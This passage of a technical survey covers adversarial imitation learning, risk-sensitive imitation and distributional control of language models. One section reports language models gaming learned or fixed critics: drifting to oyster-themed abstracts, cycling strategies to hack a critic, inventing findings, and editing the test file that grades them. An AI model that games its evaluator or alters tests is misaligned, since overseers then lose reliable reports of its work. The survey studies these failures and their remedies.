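The critic's size sets the limit, so more real data does not solve this problem. A larger critic helps, but the number of outcomes that the fake distribution needs grows only in proportion to the critic's parameter count. Arora and colleagues also prove that a match on a weaker measure, the neural net distance, carries over from the training sample to the real distribution. This measure counts only differences that networks of the given size can detect.

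### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The formula that turns the critic's output D into a reward can also mislead an agent. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined the common choice −log(1 − D), which is never negative. An agent that finishes its task stops collecting this reward, so it may collect more by not finishing.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. A fully trained critic gives D the value 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. If each later step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the returns are

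expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

looping agent: 0.69 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44.

The critic correctly identifies the backward move as something the expert never does, yet the loop earns more than the expert's own route.

The alternative reward log D has the opposite problem, because it is never positive. If a robot walks so well that the critic can't tell it from the expert, D is 1/2 and the reward is −0.69 at every step. Over a very long episode with the same discount, that adds up to about −69. A robot that falls over at once, ending the episode, might get a D of only 0.01, but it receives the resulting −4.6 only once, so it scores higher than the robot that walks well.

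A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give positive or negative rewards. But early in training the critic easily distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end episodes early.

These biases can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that a reward whose sign suits the task may give good results even without expert demonstrations. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the critic learned anything about the expert.

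Their fix extends each episode past its end. The agent enters a permanent "finished" state, an extra input tells the critic when the agent is in that state, and the critic learns a reward for it. Finishing early then earns a high reward if the expert also finished early. In the looping example, a critic retrained on discounted visits gives the expert's route a return of 70.0 and the loop 69.0. Kostrikov and colleagues combined this fix with reuse of past experience, which cut the amount of practice by a factor of ten on average.

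### Critics that react to the background

When observations are images, the easiest difference for a critic to find between the expert's recordings and the agent's may be irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting or an object on the table. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) describe this as a critical weakness of adversarial imitation. If the critic recognises the agent by such a difference, D is close to 0 whatever the agent does. The reward then no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones, so the agent learns little.

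Żołna and colleagues restrict what the critic can learn, so that it relies mainly on features relevant to the task. With this restriction, robots learned manipulation tasks from camera images by imitating human operators, without any task reward. The method clearly outperformed both ordinary GAIL and behavioural cloning.

*SeMAIL* (2023) measures the problem directly in a simulated running cheetah, with different background videos for the expert and the agent. An earlier method, V-MAIL, kept the whole image, and its critic gave the agent's behaviour a near-zero probability of being the expert's. SeMAIL separates the cheetah's body from the background and gives its critic only the body. That critic's output was close to 0.5, and the agent had a useful reward.

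However, a fix that removes background details also limits the differences the critic can detect. If the expert ran more slowly whenever a person appeared in the background, a critic shown only the cheetah's body could not detect that relationship.

### Language models and fixed critics

Researchers have recently applied the same method to language models. The demonstrations are example answers, and the critic is usually another language model that estimates whether an answer came from the examples. The method suits tasks where good answers are easy to collect but hard to score automatically.

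Two experiments kept the critic fixed, and in both the model exploited it. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its answers alone. They trained a critic on a student's answers and then froze it. After about 300 steps of training against this critic, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's.

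Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, asked a model to write a research abstract but did not specify a field. A fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each generated abstract with a real one and tried to pick out the real one. The real abstracts were all biomedical, and the judge was told this. The model's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

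A judge that is given one generated abstract at a time cannot detect that nearly all the others share its subject. Retraining the judge on the model's current output lets it use that pattern. Once oysters are common in the generated abstracts and rare in the real ones, the subject becomes evidence that a model wrote the text. When Bou and colleagues retrained a judge this way, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

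Ye and colleagues also found that a critic trained alongside the student remained stable for thousands of steps, with no sign of gaming. Their largest student scored 52.1 with an automatic judge, and the teacher scored 51.7. But they chose the final version of each model partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so they did not rely on the critic alone to prevent long answers.

A small simulation by Ye and colleagues suggests that a student can also learn only part of what the teacher does. The teacher's distribution over ten outputs had several peaks, but the student could represent only one. Ordinary training on the teacher's outputs spread the student's probability over all ten, while adversarial training concentrated it on the peaks the student could reach.

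### Gaming a critic that keeps learning

Continuing to train the critic doesn't always stop the policy from gaming it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced RARO, in which a single language model acts as both policy and critic. As critic, it reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Cai and colleagues found that the policy learned to cycle through a fixed set of strategies to "hack" the critic. When the critic learned to recognise one strategy, it forgot others, and the policy could return to them.

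Their repair draws half of the critic's training comparisons from a store of all past answers. Without the store, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. The critic eventually rated every comparison a tie, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35.4% on a set of maths problems without the store and 41.3% with it. With the full method, training was stable on maths and arithmetic, but both the rewards and the measured quality still oscillated on poetry.

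*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points to an underlying cause. A critic's reward depends on which of the student's answers it trained against, so the reward changes whenever the student does. The paper adds persistent comparisons to stabilize the reward, while the student still learns from its newest answers.

Bou and colleagues saw similar cycles when they trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. New features of the generated text fooled the judge until it adapted. The judge also trained on past outputs and continued to recognise features that had fooled it before, but the quality of the abstracts still fluctuated.

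### Style, correctness and invented findings

A critic can teach a model to answer correctly if the critic learns what makes the examples correct. The table compares models trained only with a critic to models rewarded by an exact checker and models fine-tuned directly on the same examples.

| Task | Critic only | Exact checker | Fine-tuned on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles (Cai and colleagues) | 54.4% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
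| Maths problems, largest model (Cai and colleagues) | 57.5% | 66.2% | 42.3% |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers (Bou and colleagues) | 94.9% | 93.8% | 0.5% |
| Deriving chemical formulas (Bou and colleagues) | 81.6% | 67.9% | 94.5% |

The critic was usually almost as good as the checker, and sometimes better. Bou and colleagues suggest this is partly because an exact checker treats all wrong answers alike, while the critic can give a higher probability to an answer that is nearly right. However, they trained the critic-only models for longer. Their tasks also have short answers, such as a number or a formula, which leave little room for imitating style.

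The results depended heavily on the size of the critic. On a coding version of the arithmetic puzzles, Bou and colleagues' model averaged 0.72 when trained with a critic of 1.7 billion parameters and 0.88 with one of 32 billion. It averaged 0.86 when trained with the exact checker. This fits the theory that a match rules out only the differences the critic can detect.

When an output can have the right style without being correct, a critic may teach only the style. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to fix bugs, with human fixes as examples. When they used only a critic, the model learned to make small edits like those people make, but the share of fixes that worked did not rise. The text of an edit shows its size but not whether it is correct. Training only on whether the code passed its tests had the opposite effect, and the model often rewrote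 whole programs.

Damani and colleagues' solution is to multiply the two rewards, so a fix gets no reward unless it passes the tests. Among fixes that pass, the more human-looking ones get a higher reward. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones.

The same combination discouraged cheating on puzzles where the model could edit the test file that graded it. Training on the test result alone taught the model to change the tests. With the critic added, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the critic treated it as a sign of model-written text. A tenth of the example solutions contained cheating, so a perfect imitator would have cheated more often than the trained model did.

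For stories, they found that a critic reading the full text relied heavily on length, and the stories' length then swung widely during training. When they instead showed the critic a short description of each story's plot, style and tone, training became more stable and the stories scored better. But this means choosing features by hand again, because the critic can't compare anything the descriptions leave out.

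Two critics can assess the same text very differently. In Bou and colleagues' work on grant abstracts, human scientists saw a real abstract and a generated one with the same title, and misidentified which was generated 55% of the time, close to chance. Five strong language models made that mistake only 35% of the time, so the generated abstracts still differed from the real ones in ways the scientists missed.

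Later in training, the model's abstracts also became more convincing because they included preliminary findings to justify their hypotheses, as real proposals do. The model had received only a title, so these findings were invented, but neither test penalised them. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge, so that the judge could compare an abstract's claims with the evidence.

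## Imitators that differ from the expert in their worst runs

GAIL's critic scores one state-action pair at a time, but the cost of a failure can build up over a whole episode. An imitator can therefore match an expert's average cost, or even its whole occupancy measure, and still have bad episodes that are far worse than the expert's.

### The average of the worst episodes

Suppose an expert's costs in ten episodes are 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, which average 10. An imitator whose costs are 6 in nine episodes and 46 in the tenth has the same average.

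Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of episodes. For the worst 10%, which is one episode here, CVaR is 12 for the expert and 46 for the imitator. For the worst 20%, it is 11.5 for the expert and 26 for the imitator. Over all episodes, CVaR is the ordinary average, which is the same for both.

A simpler measure, value at risk, is the cost that a policy does not exceed in a stated share of episodes. At 90%, it is 11 for the expert and 6 for the imitator, so the imitator looks safer, but value at risk doesn't measure how bad the remaining 10% of episodes are.

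An imitator can be close to the expert on average but differ greatly from it in the worst episodes. If an imitator copies the expert except that a tenth of its episodes incur an extra cost of 10, its average cost rises by 1, but its CVaR for the worst 10%, the average cost of those episodes, can rise by 10. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) prove more generally that when two occupancy measures are within a Wasserstein distance of ε, the CVaRs for the worst fraction α can still differ by ε/α.

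### Equal visits, unequal totals

Suppose a controller sets a pump to low or high for each of two hours. Each hour on high causes 1 unit of wear. The table compares three controllers that each toss a coin to choose the first hour's setting.

| Second hour | Total wear | Mean | Variance | CVaR, worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other setting | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A new coin toss | 0, 1 or 2 (probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
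| The same setting | 0 or 2 (half the time each) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In each hour, all three controllers use each setting in half of the episodes, so their occupancy measures are identical. If 2 units of wear burn out the pump, the first controller never burns it out, the second does so in a quarter of episodes, and the third in half. A critic that compares single state-action pairs cannot distinguish the controllers, however long it trains.

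The first and third controllers have to remember the first hour's setting. If two policies have no such memory and their occupancy measures are equal, their returns have the same distribution, because both policies choose each action with the same probability in every state they visit. If the worst episodes of two such policies differ, their occupancy measures must not match exactly.

### GAIL's worst episodes

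In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) measured the worst episodes of GAIL imitators on five simulated robot tasks. They reused Ho and Ermon's expert policies, with 18 to 240 demonstrations per task. They ran each policy for 50 episodes and averaged the costs of the worst 10%, or about five episodes. Lower costs are better, and a negative cost is a gain.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
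| Reacher | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −2,674.65 | −1,347.60 | −3,727.94 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,356.67 | −2,220.64 | −2,945.76 |
| Walker | −2,310.54 | −3,359.29 | −3,939.99 |
| Humanoid | −4,591.43 | −1,298.80 | −4,640.42 |

GAIL's worst episodes were worse than the expert's on every task except Walker. The Walker result may be chance, since one extra early fall by the expert could account for it. The difference totals about 5,200 over five episodes, and the expert earned more than 5,400 in at least 90% of episodes.

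The last column shows the remedy that Santara and colleagues proposed, Risk-Averse Imitation Learning (RAIL). It adds a penalty to GAIL's objective, equal to a weight times the CVaR of the imitator's costs. The imitator doesn't know the true costs, so the critic's output stands in for them. During training, RAIL uses the fact that CVaR for the worst fraction α is the smallest value, over all thresholds ν, of

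ν + (average amount by which costs exceed ν) / α.

For the imitator with nine costs of 6 and one of 46, a threshold of 6 gives an average excess of 4. Dividing that excess by 0.1 and adding the threshold gives 6 + 4/0.1 = 46. RAIL adjusts the threshold and the policy together.

RAIL's worst episodes were better than GAIL's on all five tasks and better than the expert's on three. RAIL is designed to reduce risk however much risk the expert takes, so on Hopper it improved on the expert rather than matching it. It also had an extra setting, the weight on the penalty, which Santara and colleagues tuned separately for each task.

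### Did the averages match?

Santara and colleagues concluded that GAIL is unreliable for uses such as surgery and driving. But they did not list average costs beside the CVaRs, so their results don't show whether GAIL matched the expert's average and failed only in its worst episodes, or did worse throughout.

Ho and Ermon published averages and standard deviations over 50 episodes for the same tasks and numbers of demonstrations. The worst tenth of any set of numbers averages at most three standard deviations below the mean, so these figures limit how bad the worst episodes could have been. The table compares that limit with what Santara and colleagues measured, with costs converted back into returns.

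| Task | Expert's mean return | GAIL's mean return | Lowest possible mean for GAIL's worst tenth | Mean that Santara and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,571 | 3,561 | 3,552 | 1,348 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 4,840 | 4,554 | 2,221 |
| Walker | 6,717 | 6,832 | 6,068 | 3,359 |
| Humanoid | 9,575 | 10,362 | 10,178 | 1,299 |

Ho and Ermon's imitators matched or beat the expert's average on these four tasks and could not have had episodes as bad as the worst that Santara and colleagues found, so the two papers must describe imitators of very different quality. The test conditions probably differed too, because the expert's worst tenth on HalfCheetah averaged 3,357 in the later test but could not have averaged below 4,146 in Ho and Ermon's. On Reacher, Ho and Ermon's imitator was worse than the expert even on average, with a mean cost of 8.25 against 4.09. The best version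 with a bonus for random actions reduced this to 5.04.

The published numbers therefore do not show that GAIL matched the expert's average and failed only in rare episodes. Lacotte and colleagues also did not see such poor results when they used the same GAIL code. They found this unsurprising because the simulated robots respond deterministically and the policy is the only source of randomness.

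Because the expert and the imitators were networks that chose actions from the current state alone, an exact match of occupancy measures would have made their worst episodes match too. The differences that Santara and colleagues found are therefore evidence of imperfect training rather than of a flaw in the target.

### Separating a general shortfall from bad worst cases

Lacotte and colleagues made the tasks noisier and reported both averages over all episodes and CVaRs, which here are averages over the worst 30% of episodes. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a fifth of pushes to the left had a random strength. On the two robots, they added noise to the costs.

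They also changed the objective. RAIL compares the imitator's worst episodes with the expert's average, so it doesn't account for how much risk the expert accepted. Their method, risk-sensitive GAIL, compares both the imitator's average and its CVaR with the expert's. It aims to minimize the imitator's average cost while keeping its CVaR no worse than the expert's.

The table gives costs, averaged over the last 100 policies of ten training runs.

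| Task | Measure | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Mean | −333 | −296 | −315 | −319 |
| | Worst 30% | −294 | −109 | −163 | −208 |
| Pendulum | Mean | 162 | 907 | 1,150 | 908 |
| | Worst 30% | 401 | 1,495 | 1,527 | 1,419 |
| Hopper | Mean | −6,096 | −5,428 | −5,638 | −5,622 |
| | Worst 30% | −5,590 | −4,913 | −5,141 | −5,202 |
| Walker | Mean | −7,651 | −6,542 | −6,894 | −6,921 |
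| | Worst 30% | −6,440 | −5,341 | −6,012 | −6,111 |

On Hopper, GAIL's mean was 668 worse than the expert's, and its worst 30% of episodes were 677 worse. On Walker, the gaps were 1,109 and 1,099. GAIL trailed the expert by about as much in good episodes as in bad ones, so its worse overall performance explains essentially all of the gap in the worst episodes.

On CartPole, by contrast, GAIL's mean was only 37 worse than the expert's, but its worst 30% of episodes were 185 worse. The other 70% must have averaged −376, which is better than the expert's −350, so the entire shortfall came from the worst episodes. This may be partly because Lacotte and colleagues trained the CartPole expert to limit its worst episodes, but trained the Hopper and Walker experts only to do well on average. They also trained the Pendulum expert to limit its worst episodes, but no method came close to that expert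 on either measure.

Risk-sensitive GAIL closed about half of the gap with the expert in CartPole's worst episodes. On Walker, it cut the gap in the mean by a third and the gap in the worst 30% of episodes by more than two thirds. Its advantage over RAIL on the two robots was small compared with the variation between runs. A version based on Wasserstein distance did much worse on CartPole, which Lacotte and colleagues attribute to the small networks they used.

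They trained on 100 demonstrations per task, more than Ho and Ermon needed for most tasks, because only the worst episodes are informative about CVaR. If CVaR is measured over the worst 10% of episodes, for example, only ten of the 100 demonstrations are relevant.

### Matching the whole distribution of returns

Matching the expert's average return and one CVaR still leaves most of the return distribution unconstrained, so an imitator could match both and differ in its worst 1% of runs. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, instead minimise the Wasserstein distance between the imitator's and the expert's return distributions.

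If that distance is at most ε, the expected returns differ by at most ε, and the CVaRs for the worst fraction α of runs differ by at most ε/α. With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of T steps, the variances differ by at most 4Tε. The CVaR bound weakens quickly for rare failures. With five steps and an ε of 0.05, the average returns in the worst 10% of runs can differ by up to 0.5. The bound is uninformative for the worst 1%, because it allows a difference of 5, the full range of possible returns.

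Total variation distance is stricter than Wasserstein distance, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that for some experts, the number of demonstrations it requires grows exponentially with episode length. With 11 states and 7 steps, even 999,999 demonstrations can leave an expected distance of at least 0.18. In their construction, every possible course of an episode has a slightly different return, so to match the returns in total variation, an imitator must learn how often the expert follows each course. These small differences in return have little effect on Wasserstein distance.

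### Why the imitator needs a memory

Most imitation methods produce policies that choose actions using only the current state and perhaps the step number. Lazzati and Metelli give a three-step example in which this information is not enough to copy the expert. The agent first moves at random to one of two states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent can choose a reward of 1 or 0. The expert chooses 1 only if its earlier reward was 0, so its return is always 1.

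The final state doesn't record what happened earlier. A policy without memory can only choose 0 there with some fixed probability p, and its return is

0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability (1 − p)/2.

Half of the imitator's episodes miss the expert's return by 1, whatever p is, so the Wasserstein distance is always 0.5. When p is one half, the imitator's mean return equals the expert's.

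Remembering the whole episode would solve this, but there are usually far too many possible histories. Lazzati and Metelli prove that also tracking the total reward so far is enough. For each combination of state, step and running total, the imitator takes each action as often as the expert did. Its distribution of returns then equals the expert's, even if the expert's actions depended on the whole history.

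The running total can take a huge number of values, so they round each reward to the nearest multiple of a small number θ. Over T steps, this adds at most Tθ to the distance. With five steps and a θ of 0.05, the policy has to distinguish only about 100 totals, and rounding adds at most 0.25.

### RS-BC and RS-KT

Lazzati and Metelli base two algorithms on this result. RS-BC (risk-sensitive behaviour cloning) needs only the demonstrations and the reward function. It counts how often the expert took each action for each combination of state, step and running total of reward, then chooses actions in the same proportions. Where it has no data, it picks actions at random.

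RS-KT also needs to know how the environment responds to actions. It records only the demonstrations' returns, then searches for the policy whose distribution of returns is closest to theirs. The search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently, although the search becomes slow for large environments.

To come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ in an environment with S states and A actions, the algorithms need at most about this many demonstrations, ignoring constants and, for RS-BC, some logarithmic factors:

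RS-BC: S × T⁶ × (A + ln(1/δ)) × ln(1/δ) / ε³

RS-KT: T² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

Halving the permitted error multiplies the first bound by eight and the second by four. RS-KT only has to estimate the distribution of a single number, so its bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. Lazzati and Metelli have not proved that either algorithm needs as much data as its bound specifies.

RS-KT is more efficient, but it matches less of the expert's behavior. In the delivery example, suppose the engineers know the penalties for distance and turns but not the one for passing a school. The known penalties total 10 for both of the driver's routes, and 6 and 14 for the two school routes, so matching the distribution would keep the imitator off both school routes. But a fifth route with 5 km and 5 turns would also total 10. If it passed the school, RS-KT could choose it every time. RS-BC copies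 the driver's choices, so with enough demonstrations it would avoid that route.

### Tests on small random problems

Lazzati and Metelli generated 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five steps, and random experts whose actions depended on the past. They compared their algorithms with behavioural cloning and with MIMIC-MD, a standard method that also uses knowledge of how the environment works. Neither baseline uses memory. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between each method's returns and the expert's, on a scale where returns range from 0 to 5.

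| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The methods without memory stopped improving at an error of about 0.07, while the new methods kept improving. That error is small compared with the 0.5 in the three-step example, so memory mattered much less for these random experts than it can in the worst case. When the experts used no memory, ordinary behavioural cloning did best, with an error of 0.003 after 10,000 demonstrations.

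Coarse rounding hurt RS-KT most. With θ at 0.5, its error stayed at about 0.11 even with 10,000 demonstrations, which is higher than the error of behavioural cloning. RS-BC still reached an error of 0.022.

In environments with 300 states and five actions, RS-BC's error was about 0.17 after 10,000 demonstrations, no better than after 20. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RS-KT there because the linear program would have taken too long. They tested only its first step, which estimates the expert's returns, and found an error of no more than 0.008. They reason that the finished policy's error would be at most twice that.

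### When nobody knows the reward

Both algorithms assume that the reward function is known, but imitation learning is most useful when it isn't. Lazzati and Metelli extend them to rewards that belong to a given finite list or are a weighted sum of known features.

When the reward is completely unknown, the goal is a policy that matches the expert's distribution of returns under every possible reward at once. If the environment is known, on the order of S × A × T³ × ln(1/δ) / ε² demonstrations are enough in principle. But the policy can no longer use the running total of reward as its memory, because calculating that total requires knowing the reward, and the paper gives no practical way to compute the policy.

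In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) infer the reward from the demonstrations and allow it to be random. Their method looks for a reward under which the expert is at least as likely as the imitator to exceed any given return, instead of comparing average returns. The imitator then maximises its average return over the worst 5% of episodes, according to the inferred reward.

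The tests used simulated robots that sometimes incurred a large penalty for unsafe movement. The running robot HalfCheetah, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit. The experts had learned to limit their worst episodes, and the imitators learned from ten demonstrations without any practice. On HalfCheetah, the new method scored 3,469 and the expert 3,540. Behavioural cloning scored 2,828, and ValueDICE, which works with expected returns, scored 1,259.

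In a further HalfCheetah test, Wu and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the worst variant got 0 and the full method got 1. The four variants that matched only the mean scored between 0 and 0.33. These scores measure overall performance rather than the worst episodes, but in a plot of 200 episodes, the full method's returns were also distributed more like the expert's than a mean-matching method's were. The researchers chose the 5% themselves, and the method works well only if that choice is reasonably close to the expert's real attitude to risk. They leave learning that attitude from the demonstrations to future work.

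## Language models trained to hit set proportions of content

Imitators take their targets from recorded behaviour, but people sometimes want to change that behaviour. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies. Only about 7% of the biographies it then wrote were about women, and the researchers wanted half to be about women.

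Generation with distributional control lets a user set the average of any feature that a program can compute from a text. A target of 100% applies to every text, such as a requirement that each one be about sport, while a target of 50% applies only to the whole collection. An ordinary reward cannot express the 50% target. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a reward scores one text at a time. If the reward is for biographies of women, a model that maximises it writes only biographies of women.

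Many distributions meet a 50% target, including one that repeats a single biography of a woman and a single biography of a man. Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, so that the new model keeps as much of the original's fluency and variety as possible.

### The closest distribution that meets the targets

Let a(x) be the probability that the original model gives to text x, and let φ₁ to φₖ be the features. The closest distribution is

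p(x) = a(x) × exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)) / Z,

where the weights λ₁ to λₖ bring each feature's average to its target, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exponential tilt from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, except that it starts from a language model instead of an even distribution.

To see why no other distribution is closer, take any distribution c that meets the same targets. By the definition of KL divergence,

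KL(c, a) = KL(c, p) + the average under c of ln(p(x)/a(x)).

The logarithm in the last term equals λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x) − ln Z, a weighted sum of the matched features plus a constant. Its average is therefore the same under c as under p, and under p it is KL(p, a). So

KL(c, a) = KL(c, p) + KL(p, a).

Since KL(c, p) is positive unless c equals p, every other distribution that meets the targets is further from the original model.

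No finite weight can bring a yes-or-no feature to exactly 100%. When the target is 100%, the closest distribution gives zero probability to every text without the feature and keeps the original odds among the texts that have it.

### Four biographies

Suppose the original model can write only four texts, and 10% of its output is about women. The target is 50%. The tilt multiplies the probability of both texts about women by e^λ before normalising, so λ must satisfy

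0.1 × e^λ / (0.1 × e^λ + 0.9) = 0.5.

This gives e^λ = 9, so λ = ln 9, or about 2.2.

| Biography | Original model | Multiplier | After dividing by Z = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, scientist | 6% | 9 | 30% |
| Woman, athlete | 4% | 9 | 20% |
| Man, scientist | 30% | 1 | 16.7% |
| Man, athlete | 60% | 1 | 33.3% |

Texts with the same value of the feature keep their relative odds, so the two texts about women stay at 3 to 2 and the two about men stay at 1 to 2. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.51 nats. A model that wrote only the texts about the woman athlete and the man scientist, half the time each, would also reach 50%, but its divergence would be 1.52 nats.

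The tilt still changes untargeted features. The share of texts about scientists rises from 36% to 46.7%, because women in the original model's texts were more often scientists than men were.

### Fitting the weights and training the model

Real models can write too many texts to list, so Khalifa and colleagues estimate the weights from 20,000 samples of the original model. For any trial weights, each sample counts exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)) times, and the resulting feature averages estimate those under the tilted distribution. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the squared differences between these estimates and their targets add up to less than 0.01. With a single feature, the estimated proportion can therefore miss its target by up to 10 percentage points.

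The result is a formula that scores finished texts. It cannot write them, because a language model produces one token at a time and the formula does not give the probability of the next token. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a second model to approximate the tilted distribution, repeating four steps:

1. A sampling model, which is at first the original model, writes a batch of texts.
2. Each text gets an importance weight, which is its score under the formula (without dividing by Z) divided by the probability that the sampling model gave it.
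3. The model in training adjusts to make each text more likely, in proportion to its weight.
4. If the model in training is now closer to the target than the sampling model is, it becomes the new sampling model.

In the four-text example, biographies of women start with a weight of 9 and those of men with a weight of 1. The procedure reduces the KL divergence that has the target distribution as its first argument, which penalises the model for leaving out texts that the target includes.

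The weights can make training very noisy. Korbak and colleagues subtract a baseline from them, so that a text the model already writes at the right rate has no effect on training. In one test, every text had to contain the word "amazing". With batches of 256 texts, half the model's output contained the word after a million samples when the baseline was used, but the share never reached half without it.

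### How close the biographies came

Khalifa and colleagues first set a target for women alone, then set four targets for professions in a separate run.

| Feature | Original model | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sport | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

In four more runs, every biography had to be about one profession and half had to be about women.

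| Required profession | In the profession (target 100%) | About women (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Every proportion moved towards its target, and none overshot. The changes were large, but the largest requested changes fell well short of their targets. The tolerance in fitting the weights cannot explain the whole shortfall, since it allows an error of 10 points and the women-only run missed by 13. The rest must come mainly from the second model's failure to reproduce the tilted distribution.

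Another experiment suggests that this failure is hard to avoid. Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2 and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of these and tested it on the rest. When the model fitted the held-out texts best, only 56% of its output contained the word. Further training raised that share, but only as the model began to memorise its training examples.

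Filtering can close most of the gap after training. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) used *disco*, a software toolkit for distributional control, to train a model that wrote "amazing" in 57% of its texts and had a KL divergence of 1.47 nats from the target. They then accepted or rejected each text with a probability based on its score under the formula. All the accepted texts contained the word, and the divergence fell to 0.08 nats, but the filter discarded nine out of ten texts.

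### Repetition under plain reward maximisation

A reward can express a target of 100%, so Khalifa and colleagues could compare their method with reinforcement learning on tasks with that target. They ran 17 of these, each requiring a particular word, a word from a list, or a particular classification by a classifier.

Plain reward maximisation quickly reached high rates of the required content, but the text became badly repetitive. When the required word was "Vampire", the model wrote it over and over. When the model had to write texts that a classifier would label "very positive", one began "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality".

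A model can also repeat itself across texts that are individually fluent. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model for the same classifier with a KL penalty and sampled 10,000 texts from it. The sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" appeared 4,418 times, and another news-site slogan appeared 3,560 times. The classifier accepted both. Such repetition affected 5 of the 17 tasks.

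A third model used the tilted distribution's own score as its reward, and all 10,000 of its texts were the sentence about journalism. A model that maximises probability ends up writing only the most probable text, instead of writing each text in proportion to its probability, as matching the distribution requires. Distributional control gave the most varied output of the four methods, but on average it met the requirements slightly less often than training with the KL penalty.

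### Meeting a proportion in form only

Whether a model hits its target depends on how the program measures the feature. In the biography experiments, the program counted a text as being about a woman if enough of its personal pronouns were "she", "her", "hers" or "herself", and as being about a profession if it contained a word from that profession's list. The science list included "student", and the business and politics list included "queen" and "communist".

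One printed sample from the business and politics run describes "an american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and continues "he is also a journalist". The word "journalist" meets the profession requirement, although most of the description is about entertainment. The subject would count as a man because of the pronoun "he".

Kruszewski and colleagues found a clearer failure when they tuned a chatbot to seem extraverted, observant, feeling and spontaneous. A classifier scored each trait from 0 to 1, with a target average of 0.8 for each. Tuning raised the averages from 0.42–0.59 to 0.56–0.69. But when asked for the best advice it had ever received, the tuned chatbot replied, "Human beings do not belong to a single continent". The classifier gave this reply 0.86 for extraversion and 0.84 for observance, and no feature measured whether a reply answered the question.

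A model can meet a proportion while its other behaviour gets much worse. Kruszewski and colleagues trained several models on the "amazing" task with the same total number of samples but different batch sizes. The models trained with small batches produced the word at good rates, but their divergences from the target were "almost off the chart", which indicates that the text had deteriorated.

Other failures follow from the mathematics, whether or not anyone has observed them. In the four-text example, women were 1 in 6 of the original model's scientists and 1 in 16 of its athletes. After the tilt, they are 64.3% of the scientists and 37.5% of the athletes. The overall share is exactly 50%, but neither profession is balanced. The tilt multiplies the odds of a woman by 9 in both professions, so the odds remain three times as high among scientists as among athletes. Khalifa and colleagues report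 the share of women only for each model's whole output, so their results do not show whether the professions in their models were similarly unbalanced.

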